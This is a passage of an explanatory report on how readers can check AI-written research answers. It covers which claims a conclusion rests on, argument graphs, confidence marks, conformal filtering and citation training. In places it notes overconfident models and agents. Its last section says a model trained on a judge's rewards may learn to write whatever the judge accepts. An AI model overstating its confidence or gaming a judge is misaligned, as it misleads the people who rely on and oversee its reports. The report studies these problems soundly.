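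In both experiments, researchers wrote the documents to mislead, so the results show what can happen when a system is given a convincing falsehood, but not how often it will happen. SmoothScore's sceptical agent could catch such a falsehood only if the report also cited some of the true records.

### When it is fair to simplify

Every synthesis leaves things out, and many omissions are harmless. SmoothScore's lowest score is for "reasonable compression", where adding the missing details wouldn't change what the reader concludes. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that broad statements can be useful when the evidence justifies them.

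How much an answer can simplify depends on why its sources differ. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, distinguish five situations:

| Relation between the sources | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|
| They agree | State the answer plainly |
| They cover different parts or meanings of the question | Combine them |
| They give conflicting opinions or research results | Describe the disagreement |
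| Some are out of date | Use the newest |
| Some are false | Ignore those |

B and C measured different things, so their results don't conflict. A fair summary would say that staff felt more productive, while output in one factory didn't change. Calling this a debate would be as misleading as claim 2.

Cattan and colleagues tested models on 458 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, handled real disagreements between sources properly 36.2% of the time, rising to 73.3% when it first identified how the sources were related. On questions where the sources agreed, its success rate fell slightly with this step, from 78.4% to 74.7%. Hedging was a common mistake on these questions, so a blanket instruction to be cautious could make good answers worse.

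Adding "may" or "might" is often the wrong fix. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) separates a hypothesis from the strength of the claim about it, the conditions under which it applies, and its status, such as possible or demonstrated. A writer can adjust any of these separately. "A four-day week may reduce burnout" weakens the claim but still omits what the researchers observed. "Burnout fell in the 60 firms that tried a four-day week" needs no hedge and does not claim that the shorter week was the cause.

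## Which claims the conclusion rests on

A manager with ten minutes can't check every claim in a long report. The claims most worth checking are those that would change or remove the answer's conclusion if they were false. A reader can identify them by supposing that one claim is false, leaving everything else in place, and asking whether the conclusion still follows.

The conclusion of the four-day-week answer is that the firm can keep its output with fewer hours (claim 5). This rests on claim 2, that output per hour rose, because otherwise fewer hours would mean less output. If the gain did not hold across sectors (claim 3), the conclusion would be in doubt but could still be true, because the gain might hold in the firm's own sector. If burnout did not fall (claim 1), the firm would lose a good reason to change its hours, but the conclusion about output would not be affected.

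*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) applies almost the same test to the stored memories of AI agents, to find which memories need revising when another becomes invalid. It grades one statement's dependence on another as strict if the statement loses its support without the other, weak if the other contributes support but isn't necessary, and none if the two only share a topic. On this scale, claim 5 depends strictly on claim 2, weakly on claim 3 and not at all on claim 1.

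The claims a conclusion rests on aren't always the ones a reader notices. Claim 1 is prominent because it opens the answer. A sentence about a firm whose staff asked to return to five days would be surprising, and a date for the first four-day-week trial might be doubtful, but the conclusion would still hold if either were false.

Important claims aren't necessarily more doubtful, either. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had people label 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Among the claims the evidence could settle, about 22% were wrong both for those that directly answered the question and for the supplementary ones.

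### Cases that complicate the test

Suppose the answer also contained a claim 6, that a trial abroad had measured a rise in output per hour. If claim 2 were false, the conclusion could rest on claim 6, and if claim 6 were false, it could rest on claim 2. By this test, the conclusion would therefore depend on neither claim, even though it would lose its support if both were false.

*Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) analyses this problem in formal models of argument, along with a related one called preemption. Suppose the system set aside an older survey because source B was newer. If B turned out to be false, the older survey might be reinstated and support the conclusion instead, so the simple test would miss that the answer as written rests on B. The paper's method can change several arguments at once while holding others at their actual status, such as "set aside".

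In practice, a reader can look for the smallest group of claims that would leave the conclusion unsupported if all of them were false. If claims 2 and 6 each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If both repeat the same press release, that chance could be as high as 20%.

Whether the conclusion rests on a claim depends on the rest of the answer, because some claims support a conclusion only in combination. "Burnout fell" is not evidence about output by itself, but combined with "exhausted staff produce less per hour" it becomes an argument that output per hour will rise. If the answer had no other argument, the conclusion would rest on both claims, and a checker who found one false could skip the other.

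A conclusion can also rest on an unstated assumption. Going from five equal days to four cuts hours by 20%, so output per hour has to rise by 25% to keep total output the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A 10% rise would make claim 2 true but still leave total output 12% lower. The conclusion assumes the rise is large enough, but a program that extracts claims from the text won't find this assumption because the text doesn't state it.

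A checker can look for such assumptions by asking what else must be true, but there is no natural point at which to stop asking. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes graphs of what a claim depends on, to help researchers debate it. It does not treat any such graph as exhaustive, because the chains of reasons may go on forever.

When an answer omits a source such as D, there is no claim to suppose false, so the test is to suppose the answer had included the missing point and ask whether the conclusion would change. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version of this test from the 2026 reviewer guidelines of ICML, a machine learning conference. The guidelines have reviewers consider whether including missed prior work would change a paper's conclusions. If the answer had mentioned that most four-day-week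 trials had no control group, it could have said at most that the firm "might" keep its output, not that it "can", so the conclusion depends on the omission of D.

### Asking for the main claims

The easiest way to find important claims is to have a model extract them, as Singha Roy and colleagues do for a report's main conclusions in SmoothScore. This would find claim 5, but not necessarily the claims it rests on.

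Niwa and colleagues' human labels have the same limit. A claim counts as "main" if it directly answers the question, so claim 5 would be main and claim 2 probably supplementary. People can apply this label consistently. When two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, all three sets of labels agreed on 96%. All six models in the study verified main claims less accurately than supplementary ones.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts picked five to eight claims central to each report and checked their citations. The LLM judge instead listed claims section by section. Their citation scores could therefore differ because they checked different claims, as well as because they disagreed about whether a citation supported a claim.

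### Building an argument graph

An argument graph shows how other statements support or attack a central claim. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, build one as follows:

1. A language model writes one argument for the central claim and one against it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments, which gives seven statements in total.
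2. The model gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1. The central claim gets either a neutral 0.5 or a score from the model.
3. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD combines the scores, starting from the outermost arguments.
4. If the central claim ends above 0.5, the program labels it true.

Let v₀ be a statement's base score. The strengths of its supporters combine into v_s = 1 − Π(1 − vᵢ), and those of its attackers combine into v_a in the same way. The final strength is then:

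v₀ + (1 − v₀)(v_s − v_a) if the supporters are stronger

v₀ − v₀(v_a − v_s) if the attackers are stronger

If the two sides are equal, the strength stays at v₀.

Suppose claim 5 starts at 0.5, claim 2 supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the factory result attacks it with a strength of 0.4. Claim 5 ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Without claim 2, it drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, which reverses the verdict, so the verdict depends on claim 2. A reader who opened source B and lowered claim 2's score to 0.2 would get 0.4, which also reverses the verdict. Freedman and colleagues prove that lowering a supporting argument's score can never raise the final strength.

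The graph shows exactly how the program reached its verdict, but the model still chooses the arguments and their scores, so it can leave out the one that matters. The graph also allows only one path from each argument to the central claim. Claim 2 supports claim 5 both directly and through claim 3, so claim 2 would have to appear twice, and a reader who corrected one copy might miss the other.

On true-or-false questions, the method was about as accurate as letting the model reason step by step. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations but reported none. *Graphionale* (2026) studies how such graphs affect readers' decisions, not whether the graphs identify the right claims.

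A second model can check a graph's structure. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, planted structural faults, such as circular support, in graphs that people had annotated. The model found nearly all the faults but also wrongly flagged almost one in ten correct graphs. Bąba and Chudziak recommend first running exact, programmed checks, which can find circular support but not a missing assumption.

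### Deleting a claim and deriving the answer again

Another method is to delete a claim from the system's notes, have the model write the conclusion again, and see whether it changes. This resembles ContextCite, except that it deletes claims instead of source sentences. If the conclusion disappears without claim 2, the model was probably relying on that claim.

As with ContextCite, an unchanged conclusion is harder to interpret, because the model may have recovered claim 2 from source B or found another argument. The conclusion can also change by chance, so the test needs repeated runs. Deleting the claim that output per hour rose only leaves open whether it rose, which is weaker than stating that it did not.

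Models can follow labeled dependencies well. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) used 64 medical and financial scenarios in which each step was labeled with what it required and what it established. GPT-4o had to name the steps that depended on a given record. When it could see the whole scenario, it gave three inexact answers, each with one extra step. In an ordinary report, the model would first have to find the dependencies in the prose.

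### Weighting scores by importance

Importance weighting is meant to correct a weakness of FActScore, which counts every fact equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) took AI answers to 6,733 questions and used a model to make two altered versions of each answer, one with the most important fact removed and one with it falsified. In one falsified answer, Geronimo became a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache.

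On open-ended questions, falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore only from 83.6% to 78.8%, and removing it left the score at 83.6%. Wanner and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o label claims as vital, okay or less important, and computed the share of vital claims that were supported. Falsifying the key fact lowered that share from 72.8% to 48.7% on questions with a single answer, but only from 82.7% to 75.4% on open-ended questions.

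A simpler check, which flags a response if any vital claim lacks support, caught 90% of the falsified single-answer responses but also flagged 45% of the originals, some of which may have contained real errors. Open-ended answers are harder because more of their claims seem vital. GPT-4o labeled about 11 of 29 claims as vital in these answers, compared with 4 of 22 in single-answer responses. Wanner and colleagues leave open where numerical weights should come from.

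Weighting can cover omissions if it starts from the sources. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extract facts from retrieved documents and have a model rate each one for relevance to the question and salience to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, they calculate:

importance = α × relevance + β × salience

weighted recall = total importance of the facts the answer covers / total importance of all the facts

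Suppose the sources yield four facts. A's burnout result and C's factory result have an importance of 1 each, and B's use of self-ratings and D's warning have an importance of 2 each. The four-day-week answer covers only the results from A and C, so its ordinary recall is 2/4 and its weighted recall is 2/6. The weighted score reflects the omission of D's warning, provided that the search found D and the model rated the warning highly.

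*MAD-Fact* (2025) weights a claim by how many strong models mention it when they answer the same question. This weight measures how common a claim is, so a caution that only one model raised would get a low weight even if it overturned the conclusion. People can set the weights instead. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) has people list what an answer must, should and should not contain, but they have to write a list for each question.

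### How the methods compare with human judgement

The closest comparison with human judgment comes from *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), in which 11 computer science PhD students judged AI-written research summaries. The automatic judge agreed with the students' majority on 83.3% of labels for key facts, but only 65.9% of labels for whether a reference was important. The reference labels cover general importance, and a reference can be important to a field without supporting a particular conclusion.

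No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people which claims, if false, would invalidate a research report's conclusion, and compared their answers with those of a model, an argument graph or a deletion test. Wanner and colleagues and Jafari and colleagues took their importance ratings from models and reported no human check of them. Models, argument graphs and deletion tests can suggest which claims to check, but nobody knows how many essential claims they miss.

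### Choosing what to check first

Knowing which claims are load-bearing isn't enough to choose an order, because some are almost certainly right and others take a long time to check. A simple ranking combines all three considerations:

priority = chance the claim is wrong × chance the conclusion then falls / minutes to check

The table below shows the ranking for the four-day-week answer, with invented figures. The third row counts "nothing important was left out" as a claim, so that the reader can weigh searching for sources such as D against checking the other claims.

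| What to check | Chance it is wrong | Chance the conclusion then falls | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 2: output per hour rose | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.032 |
| Claim 3: the gain held across sectors | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.015 |
| No important source is missing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.006 |
| Claim 4: one factory saw no change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.004 |
| Claim 1: burnout fell | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.002 |

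The priority is roughly the chance, per minute of checking, of finding an error that invalidates the conclusion, assuming a check always finds any error present. Claim 3 is more likely to be wrong than claim 2, but it comes second because it matters less to the conclusion and takes longer to check. Claim 3 would come first if a link to the exact passage cut its checking time below about 4.7 minutes.

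The reader should update the ranking after each check. If claim 2 turns out to be false, there is no gain that could hold across sectors, so checking claim 3 is unnecessary. Claims that support each other also need to be ranked as a group, since each has a low priority alone. The weakest input to the ranking is the chance that the conclusion fails, because none of the methods above provides a tested estimate of it.

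### What reviewers check

Peer reviewers already make rough choices of this kind. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers of papers on AI and human–computer interaction. The reviewers looked mainly at citations behind the research problem, the gap a paper claimed to fill and the methods it compared itself with. They tended to skip background citations, especially when the argument seemed reasonable or matched what they already knew. One reviewer estimated that only "three to five" of a hundred cited papers might be truly important.

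Researchers in a survey of 203 similarly rated citations for methods as more important than background citations and reported putting more effort into checking them. Time was a problem for 88%, and 63% had difficulty finding the exact statement in the cited source. These are self-reported habits, so they don't show whether reviewers choose the right citations to check. One interviewee checked references mainly to learn something, so importance wasn't the only motive.

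Skipping familiar background is risky. Fang and colleagues describe a short 1980 letter that reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Other papers often cited it as evidence that opioids were not addictive, and by 2017 fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that it covered only hospital patients. A reviewer who already believed the claim would have had little reason to open the letter.

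*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) sets rules for economic theory written with AI. A model working alone must separate what it has proved from what it conjectures, and flag any claim the conclusion rests on if that claim depends on a plausible but unproven step. When a result's correctness matters, a second model also tries to refute it, and a person checks each objection because many are false alarms. Valid objections usually include a counterexample or identify a specific step that doesn't follow.

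In Koren's one worked problem, on preventing the manipulation of university grades, the second model overturned three claims that Koren had initially believed. The model working alone produced the most polished of the three outputs, which was also the least verified. One problem with one operator is enough to show that this can happen, but not to estimate how often it does.

### When a model names its own key claims

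A list of key claims also implies that readers can ignore the rest. If the model that wrote the answer also writes the list, an error in its reasoning can affect both. If that reasoning left out how much output per hour would have to rise, the list will omit that assumption too. Readers who check every listed claim and find no fault may then trust the answer more, even though they haven't checked its weakest point.

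Koren notes that a model can't flag an error it doesn't detect. That is a strong objection to asking a model which of its claims are wrong, but a weaker one to asking which claims its conclusion rests on. A model could misread source B and still correctly report that its conclusion depends on output per hour. The reader would then open B and find the mistake. The objection remains strong for assumptions and omissions, which the model may not have detected.

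Suppose a report has 40 claims and its conclusion rests on four of them. The model lists five claims as the ones the conclusion rests on, and three of the five are correct. A reader who checks the listed claims checks three of the four that matter, while a reader who checks five claims at random checks an average of 0.5. Following the list is much better unless the error is in the fourth claim, which the list omits. In that case, a reader who checks only the list can't find the error, while a reader who picks at random has a 12.5% chance of checking that claim.

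Also checking one of the other 35 claims at random would catch that error only about 3% of the time, although across many reports these checks would show how much the lists leave out. For a single important report, a better safeguard is a second list from a person or a different model that has seen the question and the sources but not the first list. Before looking at either list, readers can also write down what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold. In the four-day-week case, a manager who did this might well write "output per hour has to rise by a quarter", which appears nowhere in the answer.

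## Showing where confidence drops

Ranking claims for checking requires estimating how likely each one is to be wrong. The ranking of the four-day-week claims used invented estimates, but a system could supply real ones by marking each claim with a confidence level. The marks help only if the reader knows what they measure and low marks tend to fall on the claims that are wrong.

### Three kinds of doubt

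Suppose the answer marks claim 2, "Output per hour rose", as 54% certain. That could express any of three doubts:

- **Wording.** The model might as easily have written "Productivity went up".
- **Source.** Source B may not say this.
- **Truth.** Output per hour may not have risen, whatever B says.

Readers don't need to act on doubt about the wording, but doubt about the source is a reason to open B, and doubt about the truth is a reason to look for other evidence.

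Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separate the second doubt from the third. For a claim c:

P(c is true) = P(sources say c) × P(c is true if they do) + P(sources don't say c) × P(c is true if they don't)

With invented figures for claim 2, this might be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. The total looks like mild doubt, but it hides the figure most useful to a reader, the 10% chance that the source contains the claim. Conversely, a truth mark for "Berlin is the capital of Germany" would be close to 100% even if the answer's sources never mentioned it and the reader could not use them to confirm it.

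Fadeeva and colleagues estimate the first term with a small model that compares the claim with the retrieved passages. For claims outside the sources, they remove the passages and compute the probability that the model that wrote the answer assigns to the same words. For claims in the sources, they compute that probability with the passages in place, but this can mislead because models become more confident in whatever the retrieved text says, right or wrong. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote half the passages to include errors such as false dates. The probability computed without the passages was then the better guide, even for claims that the passages supported.

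Finding the false claims remained hard. In tests of four small open models on 76 questions that needed long answers, only 10% to 17% of the claims that the best method flagged were false, averaged over possible cut-offs.

### What calibration means for a claim

Confidence marks are calibrated if claims marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Nobody can judge this from one claim, which is simply right or wrong, so the test needs many claims. Suppose a system marks 100 claims at two levels:

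| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The upper group is calibrated and the lower group is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its share of the claims:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.08

Marks can have a low ECE and still not help a reader find errors. Since 70 of the 100 claims are right, a system that marked every claim 70% would have an ECE of 0, but a reader couldn't use its marks to decide which claims to check first. The marks in the table are less well calibrated but more useful. A reader who checks the 40 doubtful claims finds 24 of the 30 errors, while checking 40 claims at random would find 12 on average.

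### Four ways to measure confidence

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a claim's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. If the model assigns 0.6 to "output", 0.7 to "per hour" and 0.9 to "rose", the product is about 0.38. Other sentences with the same meaning may account for the rest, so this method mixes doubt about the wording with the other two kinds of doubt.

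To get **stated confidence**, the system prompts the model to rate how likely it is to be right, in words or as a number. This works with any model, but the rating is itself generated text and may not match the model's accuracy. In a variant called P(True), the system asks the model whether the claim is true and reads the probability of the token "True".

**Agreement across samples.** The system answers the question again several times, with some randomness, and counts how many new answers agree with each claim. If 12 of 20 answers support a claim, 3 contradict it and 5 don't mention it, the contradiction rate is 3/15, or 0.2. Paraphrases count as agreement, so wording matters less. Generating the extra answers takes a lot of compute.

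**Probes.** A probe is a small program trained to predict errors or uncertainty from a model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. These states can contain information that the model's stated confidence lacks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the models it examined, a well-calibrated signal of accuracy and the signal behind stated confidence lie in almost unrelated directions. Probes are fast, but they need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems usually lack. Some cover only certain kinds of error. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) classify entities, such as names, as supported or hallucinated, so they would not flag claim 2, which contains no name.

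### SpanUQ and its blind spot

*SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) combines the last two methods to score the uncertainty of individual spans of text. In the paper's example, a model writes that Marie Curie "was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". SpanUQ gives "Polish physicist" an uncertainty of 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81. Curie won the physics prize in 1903.

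The researchers built it in three steps:

1. For each of 20,000 prompts, a model wrote one main answer and 20 random alternatives.
2. An LLM judge divided the main answer into claims and calculated each claim's contradiction rate, ignoring alternatives that didn't mention it.
3. A probe learned to find the spans and predict those rates from the model's internal states while it processed the main answer.

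Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples and adds less than 3% to the processing time. To test it against labels other than those it was trained on, Zhang and colleagues had five people judge 2,000 spans written by Qwen3-14B, an open model. The table shows how many errors remained after each method removed the spans it scored as least certain.

| Method | Errors in the surest 80% | Errors in the surest 40% |
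|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Token probabilities (entropy) | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| Agreement across samples | 16.1% | 12.9% |
| Stated confidence | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| P(True) | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Random removal | 18.6% | 18.6% |

The comparison gives SpanUQ an advantage because the sampling, stated-confidence and P(True) methods scored each answer as a whole and applied that score to every span. They could do better if run on each claim separately.

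SpanUQ's own result is still useful for locating errors. Of the 18.6 errors per 100 spans, 8.4 are in the 80 spans with the highest confidence, so about 10 are in the other 20. If those 20 were flagged, a reader who checked only them would find about 55% of the errors, and roughly half of the flags would be false alarms. This is much better than a general warning, but it leaves many errors in the unflagged text, which looks safe.

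The method can't detect some of those errors. If a model repeats the same falsehood in every sample, the contradiction rate is 0, and the probe learns to treat that kind of claim as certain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Ignoring omissions creates another, since a claim that one alternative supports and 19 omit also gets a contradiction rate of 0.

### How claim 2 could pass every test

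If the system reads B's headline, "Four-day week lifts productivity, survey finds", each time it answers, it could write "Output per hour rose" in 18 of 20 samples and leave the subject out of the other two. The contradiction rate would be 0/18. The headline would also make those words probable. If asked how sure it was, the model could cite the survey and say 95%. A probe trained on agreement would probably also give the claim a low uncertainty.

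All four methods measure the model's confidence in the claim, which is high because the model has misread the source the same way each time. The same can happen with smoothing, if every sample overstates the evidence. Comparing the claim with B would expose the error, but only if the comparison includes the paragraph containing "self-rated". Confidence marks therefore can't replace a check of the source, and a high mark on claim 2 could lead the reader to skip that check.

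### Conformal factuality

A confidence score doesn't tell a system how low is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cut-off from answers that people have already checked:

1. Collect n questions like those the system will face, and have the model answer them.
2. Split the answers into claims, have people label each claim as correct or not, and give each a confidence score.
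3. For each answer, find its safe cut-off, the lowest score above which every claim is correct.
4. Choose a tolerated failure rate α, sort the safe cut-offs from low to high, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this cut-off and join the rest into a new text.

With nine checked answers and a failure rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. If new questions resemble the old ones, the safe cut-off for a new answer is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places among the nine known ones. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth, and in that case every claim that survives is correct. In general:

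P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The theory also allows a system to weaken a doubtful claim, for example by changing "born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" to "born in Kentucky", but Mohri and Hashimoto's program only deletes doubtful claims.

Suppose the eighth cut-off is 0.7, and the claims in the four-day-week answer score 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60. The filter deletes claims 3 and 5 and keeps claim 2, so the answer loses its conclusion but keeps the misreading behind it. The guarantee still holds because it allows 20% of answers to fail, but nothing in the text identifies this answer as one of them.

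The guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't apply to any particular answer or subject. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) aims for guarantees that hold for each prompt, but this takes several hundred labelled answers per category. The guarantee also covers only what the people in step 2 checked. If they checked whether claims were supported, those claims could still be false. Omissions aren't covered either, so deleting D's warning wouldn't violate the guarantee.

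### What the guarantee costs

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, scoring each claim by how often it appeared in five new answers. Without filtering, about a quarter of the biographies GPT-4 wrote were entirely correct. Raising that to about 80% required deleting roughly half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, raising the share of entirely correct answers by about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims. A similar gain on mathematics problems required deleting a tenth.

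*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applies the method to systems that search up to three times, basing each search on the last. At a 95% target, the method kept between 4% and 31% of claims. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims, so the paper also reports how often non-empty answers were fully supported. The table gives the paper's results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on two sets of questions.

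| Questions | Target | Answers with any content | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, the stricter target left most answers empty and barely improved the rest. A user who receives a non-empty answer from a "95% reliable" system might reasonably expect more than 72%. These percentages are rough because each set had only 60 questions, half of which were used to choose the cut-off.

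The scoring method may explain part of the weak result. Rehman and Yeh score a claim highly if it resembles a retrieved document that also resembles the question. Claim 2 would score well because B's headline resembles both the claim and the question, but this doesn't show that B supports the claim. A better scorer keeps more of the good claims at the same guarantee, and it can be small. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as language models that stated a confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

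Chen and colleagues also tested the assumption that new questions and answers resemble the checked ones. When they chose the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, the share fell sharply when they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible falsehoods. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the checked answers restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. A company that changes its model, its search engine or the kind of question it accepts would therefore need to label new answers.

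Deletion also makes it harder for a reader to find errors, because it hides which claims were doubtful. A system could instead use the same cut-off to mark those claims and leave them in place. The manager would then see that the conclusion about output was in doubt, rather than receiving an answer with no conclusion.

### Training answers that calibrate their readers

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, 70% of the claims they are 70% sure of should be true. Under this definition, phrases such as "I am fairly sure" count as confidence marks as long as readers draw the right probability from them.

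Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model of that time, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged them into one that stated its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the merged paragraph would give the first about 90% confidence. Llama 2 7B then learned to write its own confidence statements by training on these merged paragraphs.

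The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text and training strengthens what earns a high reward:

1. The model writes a paragraph about a topic, without seeing the question that will test it.
2. A simulated reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to that question.
3. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave the correct answer.

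Because the reward is logarithmic, exaggeration lowers it on average. Suppose the evidence gives one of two answers a 60% chance of being right. A paragraph that leaves the reader 60% sure of that answer gets an average reward of 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about −0.67. One that leaves the reader 90% sure gets 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1, or about −0.98. The average reward is highest when the reader's probability matches the evidence.

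Compared with readers of answers from the same base model trained only to be correct, readers of the linguistically calibrated answers made much better calibrated forecasts, with similar or better accuracy. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science questions. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the test doesn't show how people combine statements of confidence with their own knowledge.

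The training also carried over to biographies, where Band and colleagues measured calibration claim by claim. Accuracy also rose, but they attribute part of the rise to vaguer claims. Vague claims are easier to get right, so a paragraph can be well calibrated while telling the reader little.

Applying this to research reports is difficult because the reward needs a known answer, and a question such as whether a particular firm can maintain its output with fewer working hours doesn't have one. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) says direct calibration is largely infeasible for open-ended reports because they lack reference answers, and instead estimates confidence during the research process.

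### How well calibrated current models are

In most of the recent tests, models give one confidence level per answer or task. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this gap and trains models to give a confidence level for each claim, as *LoVeC* (2025) does within long answers. The tests of leading models therefore show only indirectly how those models would mark their confidence in the claims of a report.

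Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, comes closest to the setting of deep research. Six models answered 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder included irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. These averaged 98, and 81% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely:

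| Fable 5's stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 81 | 89% |
| 80 to 89 | 26 | 65% |
| 60 to 79 | 5 | 100% |
| Below 60 | 6 | 17% |

A reader could use Fable 5's marks to decide what to check first, though the lower groups contain very few answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's marks are much less helpful because they make almost every answer look equally safe. Its overconfidence is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since the grading program rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80. Sánchez's provisional rescoring lowered this to about 50%.

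Overconfidence is worse in the middle of long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through a task stated an average confidence of 77%, while only 31% succeeded. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still too high. *DualStake* (2026) describes deep research agents as usually overconfident without special training, and trains them to state two confidence levels, one for the evidence and one for the answer. Separate levels would suit claim 2, where the two should differ.

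Greater ability doesn't guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better. Two models beat the human tester on a score combining accuracy and calibration.

The order of a model's confidence levels is often more reliable than the levels themselves. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches this conclusion about agents. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling 100 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to settle.

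Developers can correct confidence scores that are too high if they have labelled examples. Fadeeva and colleagues use isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the share of claims that were right at about that score, without reversing the order of any two scores. In their tests on long answers, about 300 labelled claims were enough. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this would lower a stated 98% to nearer 81%, but it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

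A reader choosing which of several similar claims to check next needs only their ranking by confidence. To decide whether to stop checking, the reader also needs the confidence percentages to be accurate. A manager may reasonably act on an answer if the remaining claims all show 98%, but if the true figure is 81%, about one in five of those claims is wrong.

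## Training models to show sources and be checkable

Unlike confidence marks, which describe claims a model has already written, training can change the claims themselves. It can reward answers that include evidence a checker can compare with the claims.

Training models to show their sources predates deep research systems. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser, collected quotations and cited them in its answers. The researchers steered the model using people's preferences between pairs of answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with word-for-word quotations, and raters judged both whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The quotations made this work feasible because raters could read a few sentences instead of researching each question.

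Human raters are too slow and expensive to check every claim in thousands of long reports, so recent projects use an LLM judge instead. But a model trained on the judge's rewards may learn to write whatever the judge accepts instead of supporting its claims.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a small open model of 8 billion parameters to write cited research reports. It learned first from about 16,000 example runs and then by reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. The main reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model wrote for each question. An additional reward for citations works as follows:

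1. Extract the report's claims and the citations attached to each. A citation points to a snippet of retrieved text.
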